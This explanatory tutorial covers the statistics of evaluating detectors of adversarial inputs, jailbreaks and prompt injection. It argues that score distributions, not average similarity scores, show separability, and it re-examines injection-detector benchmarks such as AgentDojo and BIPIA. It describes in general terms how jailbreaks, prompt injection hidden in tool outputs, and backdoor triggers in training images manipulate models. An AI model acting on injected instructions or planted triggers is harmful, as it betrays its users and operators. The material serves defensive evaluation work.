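# Evaluating detectors of adversarial inputs: why score distributions, not average similarity scores, show whether clean and adversarial inputs can be separated

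## How a similarity-based detector works and what its evaluation has to show

An adversarial input is one that someone has created or altered to make a machine-learning model do something its operator does not want. The standard example is a photograph with pixel changes too faint for a person to notice that cause an image classifier to name the wrong object. An attacker can also change a text classifier's predicted label by swapping a few words for near-synonyms that preserve the meaning. For language models, the usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. An input that nobody has manipulated is called "clean" or, often in papers on language models, "benign".

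The operator can try to make the model itself resistant, so that it answers correctly even under attack, or can add a detector to flag adversarial inputs. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023) argue in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* that practitioners usually prefer detection because they would rather discard a doubtful input than correct it. What happens to a flagged input depends on the application. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* how a seller in an online shop can alter a product photograph to manipulate the rankings. The shop might reject a flagged photograph, while a chatbot operator might refuse to answer a flagged prompt.

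In ordinary use, most inputs to a model are clean, and the detector has to judge each one individually as it arrives. It can mistakenly accept an adversarial input or reject a clean one.

### From an input to a decision

Similarity-based detectors form one representation of the input and another of a reference, compare the two to obtain a score, and apply a threshold to that score.

A representation is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a new vector, called an embedding, for the next layer. Embeddings from late layers tend to reflect what an image or a text is about more than its exact pixels or letters. Colombo and colleagues, for instance, use the embedding from the last layer of a text classifier. The detector compares the input's embedding with a reference, which can be another version of the same input, a set of training examples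 or an earlier query. Detector designs differ mainly in their choice of reference.

The most common way to compare two vectors u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries. The denominator is the product of their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and the cosine is 24 / 25 = 0.96. Two vectors in the same direction have a cosine of 1, two at right angles have 0, and two in opposite directions have −1.

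Cosine similarity ignores vector length. If u doubles to (6, 8), the dot product becomes 48, the lengths are 10 and 5, and the similarity is still 0.96. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two points grows from about 1.41 to about 5.39. Some detectors use Euclidean distance, while others use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the reference data spread in each direction, or a measure of how deep among the reference points the new point lies. For evaluation, these are all similarity scores because each gives one number per input.

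A similarity score of 0.96 is suspicious if clean inputs usually score 0.99, but not if they usually score 0.80. The threshold sets how low a score must be for the detector to flag an input.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, worked with ResNet-20, an image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At each layer of the trained network, they averaged the vectors of all training images in each class and used these averages as class centres. For a new image, the detector computes the cosine between the image's vector and every class centre at each layer, then adds up the cosines across layers with fixed weights to get one total per class. The highest total is the score. The calculation omits the last layers because the vectors there bunch so tightly around the class centres that similarity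 is too high to be useful. The reasoning is that a clean image stays close to one class throughout the network, whereas an attacked image starts near its true class and moves towards a wrong one, so it matches neither very well. The threshold was 0.6855, so the detector passes an image that scores 0.70 and flags one that scores 0.68.

### What four designs compare

Some detectors compare an image with a denoised copy of it. The idea goes back to *MagNet* (2017), which trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and rebuilds it, on normal examples only and treats a large difference between input and reconstruction as suspicious. Yin and colleagues pass each product photograph through a denoising network, compute a vector for each version, and measure the distance between the two vectors. They use cosine similarity to train the network that produces the vectors, but the final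 score is a Euclidean distance, so here a high score is the warning sign. They set the threshold at 0.2.

**An input's gradient and reference gradients.** A gradient lists how much a slight change in each of a model's parameters would change its error on a given input. *Gradient Similarity* (Dhaliwal and Shintre, 2018) compared the gradient of a test input with the gradients of training examples and found that the highest cosine similarity was close to 1 for normal inputs and lower for adversarial ones. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models. It pairs a prompt with a compliant reply and computes the gradient for certain parameters, relying on the fact that jailbreak prompts produce similar gradients. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* extends this to two replies, "Sure" and "Sorry".

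Colombo and colleagues take the class that a text classifier predicts and measure how deep the text's embedding lies among the embeddings of that class's training texts. An attacked text is assigned to a class it does not belong to, so its embedding should lie nearer the edge. Sun and colleagues later applied a similar idea using class centres. They compute the cosine similarity between an input's embedding and each centre, then take the highest value over all classes instead of the value for the predicted class.

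Some detectors compare each query with earlier ones, because an attacker who can only send inputs to a model and read its answers has to try many slightly different versions of an input, sometimes tens of thousands. The first of these detectors looked for similar queries within one user account. Blacklight, a later system, compares short fingerprints of each query with stored fingerprints from all users. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) also compare queries but add a second check, because consecutive stills from a security camera resemble one another too and set off false alarms.

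Some detectors compare an input with both benign and attack examples. A simple baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) compares an image's embedding with the average clean embedding and the average adversarial one. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) subtracts an input's distance to known malicious examples from its distance to benign ones, before the model starts generating its answer. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) uses text as the reference instead. Its detector measures the cosine similarity between an image and ten short descriptions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and combines the ten values into one score.

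Whether a high or a low score is suspicious depends on the reference. An attack shows up as low similarity if the reference is clean material, and as high similarity if the reference consists of known jailbreaks or a possible attacker's previous queries. If the score is a distance instead of a similarity, these directions are reversed. The direction is easy to misread in a paper. For example, Colombo and colleagues first give a general formula that flags scores above the threshold, then describe their own detector, which flags scores at or below it.

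From here on, unless stated otherwise, the detector flags an input as suspicious if its score is below the threshold. A detector that flags high values can be made to fit this convention by reversing the sign of every score and of the threshold, so that a distance above 0.2 becomes a score below −0.2. This doesn't change which inputs are flagged.

### Counting the two kinds of error

Once the threshold stands, every input in a test falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented.

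| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean inputs | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, here 90 / 100 = 0.90. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags, here 50 / 1,000 = 0.05. Together, these two rates are the detector's operating point at this threshold.

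Each rate is calculated as a fraction of the total in its own row of the table, but published definitions do not always follow this. In one of their experiments, Lee and colleagues describe the FPR as the proportion of flagged queries that do not belong to an attack. With the counts above, that would be 50 out of 140, or 36%, while the standard definition gives 5%. The wording is probably a slip. They also define the TPR as the proportion of flagged queries that do belong to an attack, so the two rates would have to add up to 1, but they report pairs such as 1.00 and 0.28.

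Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector judges correctly, is a poor substitute for the two rates. The detector in the table has an accuracy of about 95% (1,040 out of 1,100), but one that never flagged anything would reach 91% on the same inputs. Using equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs removes that distortion, but accuracy still doesn't show which errors occurred. Yin and colleagues tested their detector on a set that was about half adversarial, and on one of their two collections of product images it reached an accuracy of about 95% against the weakest attack they tried. A detector could reach that figure by catching 90% of attacks and never flagging a clean picture, or by catching every attack and flagging 10% of the clean pictures. The second result would be much worse for a shop with many honest sellers.

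A TPR reported without its FPR also doesn't show whether a detector can separate clean and adversarial images. Sun and colleagues state that their detector caught 80.28% of the attacked images at a threshold of 0.6855. This figure doesn't cover the clean images that fell below the same threshold, but another of their results gives a lower bound on their share. In the full system, an image that passes the detector goes to the ordinary classifier, while a flagged image gets its label from the middle layers. This system's accuracy on clean images was 82.77%, against 92.03% for the network under standard training. If both figures belong to the same trained network, the loss of 9.26 percentage points can only come from clean images that the detector flagged, because images that pass keep the label the network would have given them. The FPR was then at least 9%.

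Moving the threshold raises or lowers both rates together. The second check of Lee and colleagues, for example, examines the probabilities that the model assigned to one class over a run of similar queries. It tests whether each probability depends on the ones before it, as happens when an attacker adjusts each query based on the last answer. The score is the test's p-value, and low values are suspicious. With 15 queries per run, a threshold of 0.015 gave a TPR of 0.73 and an FPR of 0. At 0.02 the rates were 0.98 and 0.01, and at 0.05 they were 1.00 and 0.05. Raising the threshold therefore detects more attacks but also causes more false alarms. The more the clean and adversarial scores overlap, the more false alarms accompany the same gain in detections.

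A detector in use never sees the original version of an attacked input, so the overlap that matters is between the scores of different inputs. Dhaliwal and Shintre compared scores for the same image before and after an attack. The highest gradient cosine fell for 93 to 98% of handwritten digits, depending on the attack, and for 64 to 87% of photographs from two classes. But an attack may lower one image's score from 0.99 to 0.95 while a different, clean image scores 0.94. Any threshold that catches the attacked image then also flags the clean one.

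Papers usually offer one or more of three kinds of evidence that a score can separate individual inputs. Some give average scores for clean and adversarial inputs, as Sun and colleagues do when they plot the average cosine layer by layer. Many give the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. Dhaliwal and Shintre report values between 95 and 100% for attackers who do not know about the detector. Others give the detection rate and the FPR at a particular threshold. Colombo and colleagues, who also report the AUROC, set the threshold so that the detector catches 90% of the attacks and report the resulting FPR.

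## What a difference in average scores proves

Suppose a paper reports an average similarity score of 0.70 for clean inputs and 0.40 for adversarial inputs. The mean gap, the clean average minus the adversarial average, is 0.30. If every clean input scored between 0.65 and 0.75 and every adversarial input between 0.35 and 0.45, a threshold of 0.55 would make no mistakes. If the scores for both kinds of input were spread from 0 to 1, the same threshold could make many mistakes, even with the same two averages. The averages alone don't show which case applies.

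The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation (SD), the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

### One gap, three spreads

Assume for now that the clean and the adversarial scores both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that both have the same SD. Separability then depends only on the gap measured in SDs:

d′ = gap / SD

Statisticians in medicine and psychology know this quantity as Cohen's d. With a gap of 0.30 and an SD of 0.10, d′ is 3.

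The AUROC follows from d′ in a few steps. It is the probability that a random clean input scores higher than a random adversarial one, so draw one of each and subtract the adversarial score from the clean score. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is the gap, and because variances (squared SDs) add up, its SD is √2 × SD. The clean input scores higher whenever the difference is above zero, and zero lies d′/√2 SDs below the mean of the difference. Hence

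AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z SDs above its mean. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) contains a short proof and uses the formula in reverse, to generate artificial scores with a chosen AUROC.

The detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate takes even less work. For an FPR of 1%, the threshold has to lie 2.326 SDs below the clean mean, because 1% of a normal distribution lies below that point. The adversarial mean is d′ SDs below the clean mean. The threshold is therefore d′ − 2.326 SDs above the adversarial mean, and the share of attacks below it is

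TPR at 1% FPR = Φ(d′ − 2.326)

Here are the results for means of 0.70 and 0.40 and three different SDs:

| SD of both groups | d′ | AUROC | Threshold for 1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 | 0.983 | 0.467 | 0.75 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 0.921 | 0.351 | 0.37 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.760 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

All three detectors would have the same entry in a table of averages. Yet at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, the detector with an SD of 0.10 catches three in four attacks, while the one with an SD of 0.30 catches fewer than one in ten. The detector in the middle row misses 63% of attacks at this FPR, despite a fairly high AUROC of 0.921. The bottom row is only a rough guide if the score is a cosine, because a normal distribution with mean 0.70 and SD 0.30 has 16% of its values above 1, the maximum for a cosine.

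Loth, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery*, discuss the same problem in psychiatry, where researchers often compare the average test result of patients with that of a control group. By their account, a test needs a d of 1.66 to classify 80% of both patients and controls correctly (the normal model with a threshold halfway between the means gives 1.68), and a d of 2.7 to separate 75% of patients from more than 97.5% of controls. The effects in the autism research they reviewed ranged from 0.21 for brain anatomy to 1.1 for tests of how well people infer what others think. Even the largest of these would be far too small for a detector that has to judge every input and raise few false alarms.

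The two SDs need not be equal, and it matters a great deal which one is larger. *A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis* (2024) gives the formulas for the general case:

TPR = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(FPR))

AUROC = Φ(a / √(1 + b²))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326. The parameter a is the gap between the means divided by the adversarial SD, and b is the clean SD divided by the adversarial SD. With the clean and adversarial means still at 0.70 and 0.40, a clean SD of 0.05 and an adversarial SD of 0.20 give an AUROC of 0.927 and a TPR of 82% at 1% FPR. Swapping the SDs leaves the AUROC at 0.927 but lowers the TPR at 1% FPR to 0.05%, or about one attack in 2,000. Because the clean scores are now more spread out, the threshold has to drop to 0.235 to keep the FPR at 1%, and hardly any of the tightly clustered adversarial scores are below that. A paper that reports an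 SD only for the attacks omits the clean SD, which matters more at low false-positive rates.

### What the gap guarantees without any assumption about shape

Real scores may not be normally distributed. To work out what a difference in means implies for distributions of any shape, we can use J, the largest value of TPR minus FPR over all thresholds, which medical statisticians call the Youden index. J is 0 for a detector that flags inputs at random, because its TPR and FPR are equal, and 1 for a perfect detector.

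J can also be expressed in terms of the two score distributions. Their cumulative distribution functions, F_a(t) and F_c(t), give the shares of adversarial and clean scores below t. Because the detector flags scores below the threshold, F_a(t) is the TPR at threshold t and F_c(t) is the FPR. J is therefore the largest amount by which F_a exceeds F_c. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) identifies this as the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions lie. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) describes it geometrically, as the greatest height of the ROC curve above the diagonal produced by random flagging.

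The mean gap and J are connected as follows. Suppose that all scores lie between a lowest value L and a highest value U.

1. An input with score s lies below every threshold between s and U. That stretch of thresholds has length U − s.
2. Averaged over all inputs of a group, the length is U minus the group's mean score.
3. The same average equals the area under the group's cumulative distribution function between L and U, because F(t) is the share of inputs whose stretch includes t.
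4. So the area under F_a is U minus the adversarial mean, and the area under F_c is U minus the clean mean. Subtracting the second area from the first gives

gap = ∫ [F_a(t) − F_c(t)] dt, taken from L to U.

The expression in brackets is TPR minus FPR at threshold t, and it never exceeds J. An area with height at most J and width U − L is at most J × (U − L). Therefore

J ≥ gap / (U − L)

If average scores differ by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, some threshold must have a TPR at least 0.30 above its FPR. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks flagged and the share of clean inputs passed. At the best threshold it equals (1 + J)/2, where J is the TPR minus the FPR, so it is at least 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. If the score is a cosine that uses its whole range from −1 to 1, the same difference guarantees a J of only 0.15 and a balanced accuracy of 0.575. A narrower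 range gives a stronger guarantee. If all scores lie between 0.2 and 0.9, J is at least 0.43.

No better general bound exists, because some distributions meet this one exactly. For example, if every input scores either 0 or 1, and 70% of the clean inputs and 40% of the attacks score 1, the means are 0.70 and 0.40. Any threshold between 0 and 1 then flags 60% of the attacks and 30% of the clean inputs, so J is exactly 0.30, the difference between the means.

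### Why the gap guarantees nothing at a 1% false-positive rate

A J of 0.30 may come from a threshold that flags 30% of the clean inputs, as it does here, and few operators could accept that. At the low false-positive rates they usually need, a gap between the mean scores doesn't guarantee that the detector is useful.

Suppose 2% of clean inputs score 0 and the other 98% score about 0.714, for a mean of 0.70, while half the attacks score 0.30 and half score 0.50, for a mean of 0.40. The detector flags inputs that score below a threshold. To flag any attack, the threshold must be above 0.30, which also flags the clean inputs at 0, so the FPR is at least 2%. If the FPR is limited to 1%, the detector cannot flag any attacks, and its TPR is zero.

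By other measures, this detector is excellent. A threshold of 0.60 catches every attack with an FPR of 2%, and the AUROC is 0.98. The averages and the SDs, which are exactly 0.10 for both groups, are the same as in the top row of the earlier table. The AUROC differs by only 0.003, but the TPR at 1% FPR is 0 instead of 0.75.

The numbers are artificial, but the pattern is plausible. A small group of clean inputs, such as blurred photographs or prompts in a rare language, may be unlike the reference for reasons unrelated to an attack. If this group makes up 2% of the traffic and scores below the attacks, it hardly changes the clean average, but any threshold that catches the attacks also flags the whole group and so exceeds a 1% limit on false alarms.

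### What standard deviations add

Standard deviations do help, even for scores of unknown shape, because only so many inputs can lie far from the mean without making the SD larger. Cantelli's inequality states the limit. The share of scores that lie k or more SDs below their mean is at most

1 / (1 + k²)

and the same limit holds for the share k or more SDs above.

To prove the bound, let Z be the amount by which a score falls short of its mean, so that Z averages 0 and Z² averages SD². For any u ≥ 0, if the shortfall is at least k × SD, then (Z + u)² is at least (k × SD + u)². By Markov's inequality, the share of cases in which a non-negative quantity reaches some level is at most its average divided by that level. The average of (Z + u)² is SD² + u², so the share of scores that fall at least k × SD below the mean is at most (SD² + u²) / (k × SD + u)². This is smallest for u = SD/k, where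 it equals 1/(1 + k²). *Minimizing Chebyshev Prototype Risk Magically Mitigates the Perils of Overfitting* (2024) goes through these steps for a specific similarity score, the cosine between an input's vector and a typical vector of its class.

Suppose the gap is again 0.30, the SD is 0.05 in both groups, and the threshold is 0.55, halfway between the means. Each mean is then 3 SDs from the threshold. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, of each group can fall on the wrong side. If the scores are normal, each error rate is only 0.13%, about 75 times smaller than that bound, but a table of means and SDs gives no evidence that the scores are normal.

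A better proof could not lower the 10% limit, because the distribution in Pinelis (2010), *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli*, reaches it. For clean scores with mean 0.70 and SD 0.05, this distribution puts nine inputs in ten at about 0.717 and the tenth at the threshold, 0.55. The clean scores in the example with zero detection have the same kind of distribution. Their lowest value is 7 SDs below the mean, and exactly 2% of clean inputs, or 1/(1 + 49), have that score.

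In *Minimax Probability Machine*, Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues derived the best guarantee possible when only the means and spreads of two groups are known. For a single score, their result reduces to Cantelli's limit with k equal to the gap between the means divided by the sum of the two SDs. In this example, k is 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, so 10% is the lowest figure that any threshold can guarantee for both errors at once.

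Lanckriet and colleagues also compared their guarantees with results on five standard data sets. With a linear classifier, the guaranteed accuracy on a breast cancer data set was 84.4%, and the accuracy on held-out data was 97.2%. On a diabetes data set, the figures were 31.2% and 73.8%. Accuracy on real data is often much higher than the worst-case guarantee. But nobody had chosen the inputs in these data sets to get past the classifier, as an attacker who knows the detector will.

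To guarantee an FPR of 1% in the worst case, the threshold must be at least 9.95 SDs below the clean mean. To guarantee a TPR of 75% as well, it must be at least 1.73 SDs above the adversarial mean. The two means must therefore be about 11.7 SDs apart, compared with 3 if the scores are normally distributed. If the gap between the means is 0.30, the SD can be no more than 0.026. Few detectors will have scores that vary so little, and for the rest the evaluator needs the individual scores.

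### Two shapes that averages hide

An attack method rarely works equally well on every input. Suppose that 80% of the attacks score around 0.325 and the other 20% score like clean inputs, around 0.70, with an SD of 0.05 within each group. The average over all attacks is 0.8 × 0.325 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.40, so the gap between the clean and adversarial averages is again 0.30.

With a threshold of 0.584, the detector flags 80% of the attacks and 1% of the clean inputs. The remaining attacks have scores similar to those of clean inputs, so a higher threshold can't catch many more attacks without also flagging many clean inputs. To catch 90% of all attacks, the detector has to flag half of the remaining ones, which raises the false positive rate from 1% to 50%.

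The SD of the attack scores, 0.158 for the whole mixture, does not clearly show that there are two peaks. A reader who assumes the attack scores are normally distributed with that SD would predict a 90% detection rate at an FPR of less than 3%. A histogram would make the second peak obvious.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found such a mixture in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*. They defend against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants training images containing a hidden pattern, the trigger, so that the trained model later reacts to it. Their defence scores every training image and treats those beyond certain thresholds as poisoned. To test it, they made the trigger harder to find by masking half of its 16 patches at random and setting its opacity to 50%. Many poisoned images then fell outside the flagged region, although most of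 the strongly marked ones were still inside it. The missed images did little harm because they carried so little of the trigger that, after the defence retrained the model, the backdoor worked at most 2.4% of the time. In other settings, the missed attacks may be the ones that succeed, so an evaluator has to check how often they do.

In the mathematical appendix of the same work, Xu and colleagues argue that, whatever the cut-off, the share of poisoned images scoring above it is at least as large as the share of clean images. This is a stronger claim than a difference in averages, but even a consistent shift can be small. They therefore add a separate hypothesis that some threshold misclassifies few images of either kind.

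Equal averages can also hide a score that separates the groups perfectly. If all clean inputs score 0.6, half the adversarial inputs score 0.3 and the other half score 0.9, both groups average 0.6. An attacker might produce the high scores by altering an image until it is more similar to the detector's reference than natural images ever are. Loth and colleagues mention a possible parallel in psychiatry, where some patients might have unusually weak connections between brain regions and others unusually strong ones, with the same average as the control group.

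A single threshold cannot separate these scores. Flagging everything below 0.45 catches the attacks at 0.3 with no false alarms but misses the half at 0.9, so J is 0.5. Raising the threshold enough to catch those would also flag every clean input. The AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing. With two thresholds, a detector that flags scores below 0.45 or above 0.75 catches every attack with no false alarms. An evaluator can get the same result with one threshold by replacing each score with its distance from 0.6 and flagging large distances.

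*Statistical Evaluation of Medical Tests* (2020) points out that the ordinary ROC curve measures how well a test discriminates under a rule with one cut-off, which may not be the best way to use the test. J has the same limitation. *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022) equates J with one minus the overlap of the two distributions, but this holds only if their density curves cross just once, as two normal curves with equal SDs do. In the example with split attacks, the overlap is zero, but J is only 0.5.

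The total variation distance does register the difference. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* defines it as the largest difference in probability over any set of scores, so the set can include both ends of the scale. It is 1 in the example. The Wasserstein distance is the area between F_a and F_c, counted as positive wherever the two differ. It is 0.3 in the example, although the mean gap is 0. A Wasserstein distance well above the absolute mean gap is a sign that the attacks have moved scores in both directions. According to *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018), the Wasserstein distance is at most the score range times the total variation distance.

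### A significant difference can be useless for detection

Papers sometimes support a table of averages with a significance test. The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two groups had the same true average. A small p-value is good evidence that the averages differ, but poor evidence that a detector can tell individual clean and adversarial inputs apart.

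If the average scores differ by only 0.02, with an SD of 0.15 and 1,000 inputs in each group, the standard error of the difference is 0.15 × √(2/1000) = 0.0067. This measures how much the difference would vary from one sample to the next. The difference is 2.98 standard errors, and p is about 0.003, which is highly significant by most journals' standards. But d′ is 0.02 / 0.15 = 0.13. If the scores are normal, the best threshold has a balanced accuracy of 53%, and at an FPR of 1% the detector catches 1.4% of the attacks.

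Increasing each group to 10,000 inputs while keeping the same gap lowers p to below 10⁻²⁰, but the balanced accuracy stays at 53%. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* explains that J and the AUROC measure the size of an effect without adjusting for sample size, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test statistic is the distance multiplied by √n, where n is the sample size. Any real difference, however slight, therefore becomes statistically significant once n is large enough.

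In *Score Distributions, Not Cells*, Marrakchi, D'Ascenzo and Cultrera di Montesano (2026) call two populations distinguishable if a statistical test on samples from each rejects the hypothesis that they are the same, and separable if one can reliably tell which population a single member came from. Their example is two normal distributions with SD 1 and means of 0 and 0.2. With 1,000 draws from each, the average p-value is already close to zero, so the populations are distinguishable. They are not separable, because even the best possible classifier, with its boundary at 0.1, misclassifies about 46% of single draws. More data cannot lower this error rate, because the populations themselves overlap.

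Marrakchi and colleagues measured gene activity in single cancer cells, each exposed to one of 379 chemical compounds or left untreated, and trained three classifiers to identify the treatment from one cell. At the higher of two doses, a statistical test found a difference between almost all of the roughly 72,000 pairs of treatments, with fewer than twenty exceptions. Yet the classifiers identified the right treatment for only 24 to 31% of the cells. Random guessing among the 380 options would be right for about 0.3%, so single cells do carry some information about their treatment. Marrakchi and colleagues did not calculate the lowest possible error on these data. They infer that overlap is the obstacle because a large Transformer did little better than a simple linear model. This inference is reasonable but indirect.

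Averaging a classifier's outputs over all the cells that had received the same treatment correctly identified between 97.6 and 100% of the treatments, over both doses. The classifiers had seen every treatment in training, though on other cells, so these figures do not apply to new compounds. They do show how well an average can work when the goal is to identify a group.

### Where averages are useful

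The same arithmetic applies to a detector that judges groups of inputs. The SD of an average of n independent scores is the SD of a single score divided by √n. With a gap of 0.02 and an SD of 0.15, the average of 1,000 queries has an SD of 0.0047, so the gap is 4.2 SDs. An operator who knew that each user account sent either only clean queries or only attacks could classify accounts with a balanced accuracy of about 98%, even though the score is nearly useless for classifying a single query. That accuracy depends on accounts not mixing the two, because an attacker who hides ten attacks among 990 ordinary queries moves the account's average by only 0.0002.

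Comparing averages is also a sensible first check of direction, and it can expose a sign error in the score. If adversarial inputs have a higher average where the design predicts a lower one, either the code has an error or the attack does not affect the score as expected. An average gap near zero is a reason to look at the individual scores, but not yet a reason to discard the detector, because the attacks may have raised some scores and lowered others.

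Researchers can also use averages to answer questions about groups, such as whether a stronger attack lowers the score further, or at which layer of a network the clean and adversarial averages begin to diverge. A designer can use the answer to pick a promising layer before running a full evaluation. Reporting each group's SD and number of inputs alongside its mean helps readers at least work out d′ and the limits that Cantelli's inequality sets.

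## Collecting the scores: which clean inputs and which attacks

A score distribution describes only the inputs that the evaluator chose to score. A histogram of scores from clean studio photographs does not show how the detector scores blurred phone pictures, and the scores from one attack program may be a poor guide to those from another. The choice of clean and adversarial samples determines what every later plot and rate can mean, and no statistic can correct a poor choice.

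### What to record for each input

The evaluator needs one row per input, with more in it than the score. These invented rows are for a shop that screens product photographs:

| Input | Score | Source | Attack family | Attack succeeded | Clean original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 0.81 | seller uploads | none | – | 412 |
| 412-A | 0.44 | seller uploads | A | yes | 412 |
| 412-B | 0.79 | seller uploads | B | no | 412 |
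| 977 | 0.52 | seller uploads, blurred | none | – | 977 |

An input's source is where it came from and how it was processed. An attack family is a group of adversarial inputs made by the same method. An attack succeeded if the input made the model misbehave with the detector switched off. If the detector uses randomness, each repeated score needs its own row and random seed.

The last column matters because attacked versions of one photograph resemble one another. Ten versions of photograph 412 are weaker evidence than single versions of ten photographs, and an evaluator who treats them as independent will overstate the precision of the results. All versions of a photograph also belong together in either the tuning set or the test set. Otherwise, the test set will contain near-copies of inputs used to tune the detector.

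### Clean inputs that differ from the attacks only in the attack

If the clean inputs come from one collection and the attacks from another, a detector can separate them without recognizing attacks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 collections of prompts with about 105,000 examples, of which 47% were malicious. After Fomin merged two collections with identical system prompts, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts, five contained only benign prompts, and six were mixed. A classifier could label every prompt in the eleven unmixed collections correctly just by recognizing which collection the prompt came from. To address this, Fomin trains on all collections but one and tests on the one left out, where a shortcut learned from the others is less likely to work.

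File formats and lengths can have the same effect. An attack program may crop each photograph to a fixed size and save it without compression, while the clean photographs remain compressed files of many sizes. The easiest precaution is to make the attacked inputs from the clean sample and put the clean originals through every processing step except the attack. Two simple checks can reveal any remaining differences. One is to use a trivial property, such as file size or prompt length, as the score. If length alone gives an AUROC of 0.90, a detector's AUROC of 0.92 is poor evidence that it responds to attacks. The other is to compare the detector's scores on clean inputs from two sources, since attacks can't explain any separation between them.

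*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) re-evaluates fifteen detectors of prompt injection and shows how to build such matched samples. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in text that a language model will read, such as an email or a product review. The detectors screen the outputs of tools that an AI agent calls, such as the results of an email search or a list of bank transactions.

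Liu's main source of inputs was AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks that includes the tool calls that solve each task. Liu ran these calls in the unmodified environment, without a language model, and recorded 339 outputs from 97 tasks. All were benign because the environment contained no attacks. Liu then placed attack texts wherever the benchmark allows an attacker to write, ran the same calls again, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean run.

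An earlier labelling attempt searched the outputs for the exact attack text. AgentDojo inserts line breaks into long texts in its outputs, so the search missed every output that carried one of the three attack templates and labelled it benign. Any detector that caught these injections would have appeared to raise false alarms.

The final samples still don't match completely. The three templates gave 432 injected and 585 benign outputs, or 144 and 195 per template, which add up to the 339 outputs of the clean run. The benign side therefore appears to be the same 195 outputs counted three times, without the clean versions of the 144 outputs that an attack can reach. Some detectors wrongly flag those clean versions more often. PIGuard, a detector from 2025, flags 29.5% of the 339 clean outputs at its default threshold but only 20.0% of the benign outputs in the matched set, which implies that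 it flags about 61 (42%) of the missing 144. A threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the easier 195 would probably give a higher FPR on all 339.

The repetition also makes that threshold less certain than it would be with 585 distinct outputs, because 1% of 195 is about two outputs. For one of the language models Liu tested as judges of tool outputs, the 95% interval for the detection rate ran from 26.6 to 75.2%. Liu attributes the width to a few benign outputs with extreme scores. The intervals come from resampling individual rows within each label. If the rows are repeats, resampling whole groups of outputs with the same original would reflect the uncertainty better and probably widen the interval.

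### How far results carry over to other inputs

Liu ran the same detectors on two further benchmarks. BIPIA inserts attack texts into emails, tables and answers to programming questions. τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and Liu added attack texts to the names of its products. Here are the detection rates of five of the fifteen detectors, each at the threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the benchmark in question:

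| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard ranks first of the fifteen on BIPIA but thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its default threshold catches 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections, with the 20.0% FPR mentioned above. The clean outputs missing from the AgentDojo sample don't explain the poor result, because including them would more likely have lowered the 2.1% than raised it.

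Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Fifteen detectors form 105 pairs. Their rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo agree on 53 of these pairs and disagree on 52, so τ is 1/105, or about 0.01. BIPIA results therefore predict which of two detectors does better on AgentDojo about as well as a coin toss. τ between the two agent benchmarks is 0.28, which is not statistically significant with so few detectors.

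PIGuard's training data explain part of the contrast. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in the published data, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. The 95.1% covers only attacks from the other half, none of which appear in the training data. But both halves come from the same generator and place attacks in the same kinds of emails, tables and code, so the test inputs resembled ones PIGuard was trained on.

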